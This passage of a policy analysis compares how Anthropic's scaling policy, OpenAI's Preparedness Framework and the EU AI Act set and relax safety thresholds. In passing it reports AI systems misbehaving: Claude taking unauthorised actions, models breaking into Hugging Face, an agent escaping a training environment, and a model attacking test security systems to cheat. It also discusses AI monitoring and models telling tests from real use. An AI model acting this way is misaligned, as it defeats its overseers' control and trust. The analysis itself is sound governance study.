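Anthropic mainly argues that it faces a collective action problem, because the danger to the public comes from all frontier models together. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

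The second argument from supporters of the rewrite is that a policy without automatic halts lets the company describe dangers more candidly. Suppose the evidence leaves Anthropic's evaluators evenly split on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under a strict policy, declaring it crossed might stop development for months, perhaps because the required security does not exist yet. If they decide it has not been crossed, work continues, and nobody outside can show that they were wrong. Everybody involved therefore has a reason to read unclear results as reassuring, even without intending to deceive anyone.

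Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is some evidence of the strain. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that the model had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required. It had similarly applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution when it could not rule out that the model needed them.

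Those precautions count partly against the argument, because they show that a company can adopt a safeguard without admitting that its model has crossed a threshold, as long as the safeguard is not too burdensome. The incentive to deny a crossing is strongest when the consequence is an open-ended halt, which would support shortening or limiting the halt at least as well as it supports removing it.

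The new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must include analysis that the old policy did not require. Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it thinks it has crossed the industry thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models (marginal risk), both the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report, which is a stricter requirement than the one for amending the policy.

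*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the change qualified support. GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow in practice. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and other companies may use its example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

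### The dispute over the dropped commitment

Defenders and critics disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Defenders point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text from the start that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Critics answer that Anthropic presented the policy as a promise to delay if necessary, and that a promise to delay only while other developers do too would have sounded very different.

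Both are right about the text, since the commitment and the warning appeared in the same document. But the commitment may also have benefited Anthropic before it required any sacrifice. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. If the pause commitment was one of those practices, it attracted staff in the years when no model came near triggering it. This is the usual pattern of time inconsistency, and the recruits can't withdraw the work they did in those years.

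It is also hard to say what Anthropic had learned by February 2026 that justified the change. It already expected competition, which version 1.0 mentioned. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which pausing alone leaves the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". It could reasonably say that by 2026 it knew more about how close the race was and how little regulation to expect. But it relaxed the rule because of a forecast, which it could have written into the rule as a condition for lifting a pause.

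In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a pause of that kind. One laboratory would stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others did not follow. Careless rivals would gain a limited lead, and the pause would show whether they can be moved by example.

Irving also rejects the idea that a company will find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause. To act on such a promise, the company has to interpret ambiguous evidence about its rivals' plans, and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. The two promises that remain in the RSP have the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for either one are met. Because competitors guard their secrets, the promises may never come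 into force.

### Redrafting the AI research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research has mattered more since version 3.0. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and the two remaining promises to delay apply only to such models, as does the requirement for a full external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Redefining the threshold therefore changes when all of these duties begin.

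Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the pace of overall progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Researchers' productivity would double much sooner, because research also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers do not create. In its update log, Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

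In version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect a "dramatic acceleration", which means

- progress at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI,
- a plausible case that AI caused much of the increase, and
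- a trend that seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that pace, two years of progress happen in one, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut annual progress from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Threefold is half the old pace, because two years of it make ninefold. AI has therefore doubled the speed of progress from what it would have been without AI, but the total rate is the same as before. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend may just continue.

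This is sensible if runaway acceleration is the only worry, but Anthropic's own recommendations mention another danger at this level, that AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and manipulate the evidence. That could happen at any speed of AI progress. A company whose models did most of its research while the overall pace of progress stayed the same would meet neither test. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, would still apply to it, but that threshold doesn't trigger the promises to delay.

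The baseline has also become less fixed. Anthropic has dropped the years 2018 to 2024 and now compares progress with the fastest period of at least three model generations in which AI contributed little. If the company decides that AI contributed little in a later, faster period, the threshold rises. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three attempts to define it in under five months support that. Each redraft was a plausible answer to a real ambiguity, which shows how easily a company can relax this kind of threshold without meaning to.

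In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the model has to substitute for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. That requires more of the model, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross depends on what future models can do, so a rule that treats relaxations and tightenings differently would need somebody other than Anthropic to decide which kind of change this was.

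Smaller edits can also change who checks the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each Risk Report. Version 3.4 commits it to seeking comprehensive internal feedback but does not mention separate reviewers. The changelog mentions internal feedback only in the entry for version 3.1, among changes described as mostly clarifications.

### Who may change the policy

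The amendment rule has changed little. Under version 1.0, only the board could approve changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public's interest in the company. Version 2.0 specified that changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 keeps this procedure. It requires no supermajority, waiting period or new evidence, and it applies the same rule to relaxing the policy as to tightening it.

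Anthropic's commitment to give advance notice of changes has weakened. Under versions 1.0 and 2.0, it promised to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish a change "prior to or on its effective date", so the public can learn of a relaxation on the day it takes effect. The update log dates its notices of the 2025 revisions, which preceded version 3.0, to the day each took effect.

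The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" without a board vote. About once a year, an outside firm reviews the company's compliance, but only with procedure. The firm would check whether the board had approved a relaxation, not whether the relaxation was wise.

Under version 3.2, the Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, whereas earlier it was only consulted. Together with its veto over reports that rely on marginal risk, these powers make the Trust a veto player for some decisions, but it remains an adviser on amendments. The board could therefore consult the Trust, ignore its objections and delete its veto from the policy, much as the Hungarian parliament deleted its four-fifths clause by a two-thirds vote.

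The Trust's protection against this lies outside the RSP. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's filing to prepare for its stock market listing in October 2026, the Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Directors who ignored the trustees would risk losing their seats, but the election would come after the amendment, and possibly after the release that prompted it.

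The Trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but it too can change. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the 2026 filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the election of the Trust's directors. If that share also counts in a vote on the Trust's powers, the founders can block any change. They could also pass a change alone if the rule required a simple majority, but would need about another sixth of the votes from other shareholders if it required two-thirds.

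The trustees' independence would then depend largely on the founders, one of whom is also the chief executive who proposes changes to the RSP. For now, the founders' control may protect the Trust from public shareholders who want faster releases, but it ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. A supermajority of ordinary investors might value the Trust less.

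### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted this, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

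The RSP required none of this. Anthropic had already paused some training earlier in the year after Claude took unauthorised actions, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work until they met set criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November it paused although there had been no incident or declared threshold crossing, and it did not wait for its competitors.

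Defenders of version 3.0 can cite the pause as evidence that the company did not need a binding rule. Nine months after dropping the commitment, it accepted a delay that Amodei called very substantial in such a close race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punish every pause.

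Critics think the sacrifice is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay in reaching dangerous capabilities, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay is much shorter than the six weeks because research continues while pretraining is on hold. The group thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

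Lifland rates another of Amodei's promises higher. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. The group estimates that if the company did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the whole offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

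Some readers also wondered whether the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the company's longer record and finds that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

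The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will accept some delay for safety, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the delay threatened their lead, or of what their successors would do. Amodei has said that the company may extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders cannot check that standard. If training resumes on schedule, they will not know whether the security work succeeded or the company lost patience. A written rule could have specified the test in November.

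The pause also weakens one part of the case for version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that it could not promise to stop while others continued, but it then paused for six weeks while they did. Its leaders evidently thought that a pause of that length would not let careless rivals take the lead, so they could commit to one in the RSP without contradicting their argument about open-ended pauses.

Amodei would rather have a law that binds everyone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic had removed much the same rule from its own policy in February.

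## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and has revised it only once, in April 2025. In August 2026 its staff found that a new model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards that a model at that level would need.

### The first version

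OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model received two grades in each area, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Work to make a model safer could continue at any grade.

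For the second grade, staff ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. For example, a model that could carry out a whole cyberattack from a detailed plan counted as high. If it could only double a professional hacker's speed with safeguards on, it dropped to medium and OpenAI could release it.

The limits also applied to forecasts. In one of the document's examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach critical hacking ability within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until safeguards bring the risk down to high. An outside audit confirms the reduction before the model goes any further. Less than three years later, OpenAI faced a similar case with Astra, but with much less warning.

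### Who decides, and who may change the text

Both versions divide the work in much the same way. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which under both versions has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decisions.

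Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. Anthropic's board has to approve an amendment, whereas an amendment at OpenAI stands unless the board intervenes. A relaxation can therefore stand at OpenAI if the directors are busy or evenly split, when it would fail at Anthropic. OpenAI (2025) stated before that year's AI summit in Paris that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but changing the thresholds that govern releases does not require the committee's approval.

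The first version required anyone proposing an amendment to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The 2025 revision dropped this requirement. Neither version requires a supermajority, a waiting period or advance public notice, and neither makes relaxing a threshold harder than tightening it.

### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs strong security during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat that has no precedent. A Critical model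 also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

The table compares the two versions and sorts the main changes by their effect.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | Exploits for "all software projects", or novel attacks on hardened targets | Exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same novel attacks | Tightening |
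| Critical ability in AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Relaxation |
| Helping complete novices make a known biological weapon | Critical | No longer listed under Critical | Relaxation |
| Surviving and replicating without human help | Critical | A subject for research, with no threshold | Relaxation |
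| Persuasion | One of the four areas | Outside the framework | Relaxation |
| Internal use of models with High hacking ability | Strong security | Also safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, for large-scale use | Tightening |
| Testing during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At points OpenAI selects, if it expects severe risk before release | Relaxation |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and it is feasible | Relaxation |
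| Judging safeguards | Rerun the tests and reach a set grade | A written report, which the advisory group assesses | Disputed |

OpenAI's change log covers the new categories and the new way of judging safeguards, but not the looser rules on testing during training and on audits.

OpenAI's threshold for AI research has an advantage over Anthropic's because its baseline is fixed at 2024, so later progress cannot raise it. But the test of pace could be met very late. OpenAI's example is a new generation of model every four weeks, and that pace has to last several months. After three months, the company would already have gone through about three generations. The halt would come in time only if staff recognised a superhuman AI researcher before then.

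OpenAI gave its reasons for most of the removals. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the physical barriers to building a weapon are high. It replaced yearly safety drills with continuous attacks by its own testers. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

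Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts were divided. One outside safety researcher thought the move reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models approached them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

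In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers "harmful manipulation", which is related to a risk OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI had less freedom to omit a risk from a document written for regulators than from its own framework, where it could drop one at will.

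The change in how OpenAI judges safeguards may matter most. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. That limit applied to a model's risk grade after safeguards, so both versions of the framework allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI called the old method of rerunning the tests with safeguards in place flawed, with some justification, because a model trained to refuse can score low even if a jailbreak would restore its full ability. But the new method, unlike the old one, has no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the revision, called the standard for High models "super vague" and found it unclear how much assurance would be enough.

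### The competitor clause

The 2025 revision also added a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it

- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
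- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which also applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Critics still thought OpenAI's clause invited a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that the race was "speeding up".

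The last condition gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 20% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped just 21% and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met. The company could argue that weakening its safeguards would add little to the overall risk because attackers could already use the rival's model.

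Rivals' behaviour can also affect decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the advisory group assesses any model's safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A careless competitor could therefore lower the standard for a release, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge this publicly as an adjustment. In its posts on Astra in August and September 2026, OpenAI did not invoke the clause or cite a competitor's safeguards.

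### Astra, August 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

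OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). This may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

Ten days later the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. According to the updated article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and the newspaper agree that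 senior staff in existing teams now had responsibility for the separate risks. The dispute is about whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team.

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), from the campaign group ControlAI, discusses the newspaper's report alongside the framework's requirements for Critical models. But whatever happened to the team, OpenAI did not have to amend the framework to reorganise it. The 2023 version made the preparedness team responsible for sending monthly reports to the advisory group, the chief executive and the board, and for proposing new risk levels. The 2025 version gives no duties to a team of that name. A company can therefore weaken the staff responsible for a threshold without changing the threshold itself. It can also reorganise them for good reasons, and outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened.

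On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face. Another reason was that models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI's largest planned run of it was still on hold. The company's new monitoring system inspects the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause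 the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system had become mandatory for the most capable training runs.

### The designation of 1 September

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and chained them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It had also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

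OpenAI said in the same post that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders later. Monitors would stop tasks that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitors might also interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

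The company also published test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

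These are large improvements, but there was no published standard to compare them with, so readers could not tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate was too low or whether 85% would have been enough. Astra itself failed to refuse about one in twelve of the forbidden requests, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch those. The zero in the cheating test should also be read with caution, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

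### What the framework required

For a model at the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

OpenAI had published no such standard by the time it raised the alarm about Astra. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It also undertook to review the document at least once a year, but nearly sixteen months later the 2025 version was still in force. (OpenAI may have had unpublished plans. The public could not have held it to those.)

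The company stopped work on Astra that failed the new security controls but continued smaller-scale training under stricter ones. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted the large training run it had been holding back.

OpenAI can defend this under its framework's wording. Until 1 September, it had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and the halt lasts only until the company has specified its safeguards. By the day of the designation, it had described safeguards it considered sufficient. On that reading, though, a company can end a halt by writing down what it has already done. A rule that required an existing standard, or required someone outside the project to approve the new one, would have been harder to satisfy this way.

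The first version would probably have been stricter about Astra's release. Safeguards would have had to bring the model down two grades, from critical to medium, and OpenAI would have had to repeat the tests to show that they had. Restricting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so the first version might have allowed a limited release, but a general release would have been difficult.

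OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, about fifteen weeks after announcing it. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage from research to release. These posts explain the company's current practices but don't specify who may change them.

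### Did the threshold work?

One reading is that the threshold worked, because it made OpenAI slow down while the evidence was still uncertain. The company also interpreted its own wording cautiously. Exploits for a browser and an operating system are arguably fewer than "many" critical systems, so management could have argued that the threshold had not been met. The first version's reference to "all software projects" would have made that even easier to argue, so the 2025 tightening probably helped.

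The other reading is that OpenAI wrote the rule after the event it was meant to govern. The company set the conditions for continuing when it had a finished test result, a paused training run and a model it wanted to release. It restarted the large run three weeks after the first warning and declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after the warning.

The pauses are also weaker evidence of the threshold's effect than they seem. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the security incident, which did not involve Astra, and Fortune (2026) gives the same cause. The threshold accounts for the restrictions of 7 August and perhaps for part of the longer delay to the large run. The incident might have led to much of this even without the framework.

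The first reading seems right about why OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and the second about how it decided to resume. The framework gave staff a reason to raise the alarm and contained an obligation that journalists could quote. It included almost no guidance on how to judge when the danger was under control, so the company's leaders had to decide that themselves, under commercial pressure.

OpenAI learned from the incident how its test environments could fail, so the controls it adopted in August may be stricter than anything it would have written in 2025. But it could have written a provisional standard earlier and improved it later. It had a clear warning in February 2026, six months before Astra, when it released the first model it treated as High in hacking. A framework could require the company to publish the safeguards for the next threshold before it releases a model that reaches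 the current one. Anthropic had a similar duty to define the next level's tests in advance, but dropped it in March 2025.

### A proposal for limits that move

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had asked governments to set shared "safety bars" for when AI development should slow or stop. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a version for the laboratories in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

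*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the post's two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the initial limits should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The two executives argue that the rules have to be shared so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment.

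One suggested measure of progress is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is the geometric mean of the inverses, 2 and 8, which is √(2 × 8) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". But a perplexity score depends on the text the testers choose, and a developer can lower it by training on similar material. The score may also miss some dangerous progress. The runs OpenAI paused in August used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to complete tasks and can make it a better hacker without making it much better at predicting text.

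The second principle would correct the main failure in the Astra case, because a developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards before it crossed a threshold. The first builds relaxation into the rule from the start. That is reasonable if safety methods do improve, but Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the second principle, which would limit developers if somebody else judged their safeguards. If each laboratory judged its own, it could move the limit whenever it declared itself confident enough.

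## The EU AI Act: thresholds the Commission may change

OpenAI's proposal for adjustable limits did not specify who would adjust them. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives a similar job to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which does not sell AI models. The Commission can change several of the Act's thresholds by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law. For some thresholds, the Act forbids any change that lowers overall protection, but it has no such ban for its best-known threshold, 10^25 training operations.

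### What the 10^25 threshold does

The Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

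The presumption mainly determines who has to act first. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not belong in the category. Below the threshold, the Commission may have to find and designate the model itself, perhaps after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask it to reconsider that designation after six months if there is new evidence. If the threshold were raised, the Commission would be more likely to have to identify a dangerous model without notification from the provider, though the model would not be exempt outright.

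Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the category is meant to cover only the leading models.

The European Commission intends the category for the most advanced models. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it may change the number or add other thresholds so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". The Act supports this reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

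A threshold that follows the frontier can still reduce protection. Suppose a frontier model in 2026 can guide a novice through most of the steps to a biological weapon. By 2028 ten companies have much better models, and an eleventh releases one equal to the 2026 model. This new model may fall outside the category, although it could help the novice just as much. The Commission could reply that the new model adds little danger because better ones are available. The invented laboratory in the first section used the same argument to reset its control group.

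### How a delegated act takes effect

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26. It first consults experts chosen by the member states. If it adopts the act on 1 March 2027, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, at the same time. Each has until 1 June to object, and either can extend the period to 1 September. A single objection stops the act. If neither objects, it takes effect, and it can do so sooner if both say that they will not object.

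The Commission's change can take effect without a vote in favour. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. If 600 members attend and vote 350 to 250 against the higher threshold, the objection fails and the relaxation goes ahead. Absences therefore help the Commission, whereas in a Hungarian constitutional vote they help preserve the existing text.

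This procedure is closer to OpenAI's, in which a change stands unless the board intervenes, than to Anthropic's, in which the board has to approve it. But Parliament and the Council are more independent of the Commission than a company's board usually is of its chief executive. They also have at least three months to object, unless both say sooner that they won't, while neither company's framework sets a waiting period.

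The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before it expires, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the power expires.

Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation does not cancel delegated acts already in force. If Parliament came to regret the move to 10^26, revoking the power would leave the higher threshold in place and remove the quickest way to lower it. Restoring 10^25 would then take a new law, which normally only the Commission can propose.

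### Where relaxing is harder than tightening

The Act's high-risk category covers uses of AI such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act defines this category by a list rather than a level of capability, but removing a use from the list has the same effect as raising a threshold, because the extra duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to that use.

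Article 7 makes it harder to remove a use from the list than to add one. To add a use, the Commission must show that it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eleven criteria for judging this, including how many people the system could harm, how much they depend on its decisions and whether the harm is reversible. The removal must also not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

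Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts job applications by date of arrival could qualify, but one that profiles the applicants never can. The European Commission's *Article 6* also sets different rules for adding and deleting exemptions. The Commission *may* add or modify an exemption if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the category includes systems without significant risk, but it *must* delete one if equally good evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may decrease the overall level of protection.

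These clauses are more flexible than the American appliance clause, which protects each product's standard separately. The Commission could drop one use from the list and argue that stricter rules elsewhere make up for it. Judges would find that argument hard to check, since overall protection has no unit of measurement.

On the other hand, more institutions can bring a case. A member state, Parliament or the Council has about two months to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a delegated act, and does not have to show that it has suffered harm. A consumer group would have to show that the act concerned it directly, which is difficult when the harm is spread across the public.

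Article 51 has no such conditions. The Act was right not to ban raising the 10^25 figure outright, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. But under wording like Article 7's, the Commission could raise the figure only if it showed that removing the presumption from models between the old and new figures would not reduce overall protection. As the Act stands, the Commission only has to argue that a higher figure better reflects the state of the art.

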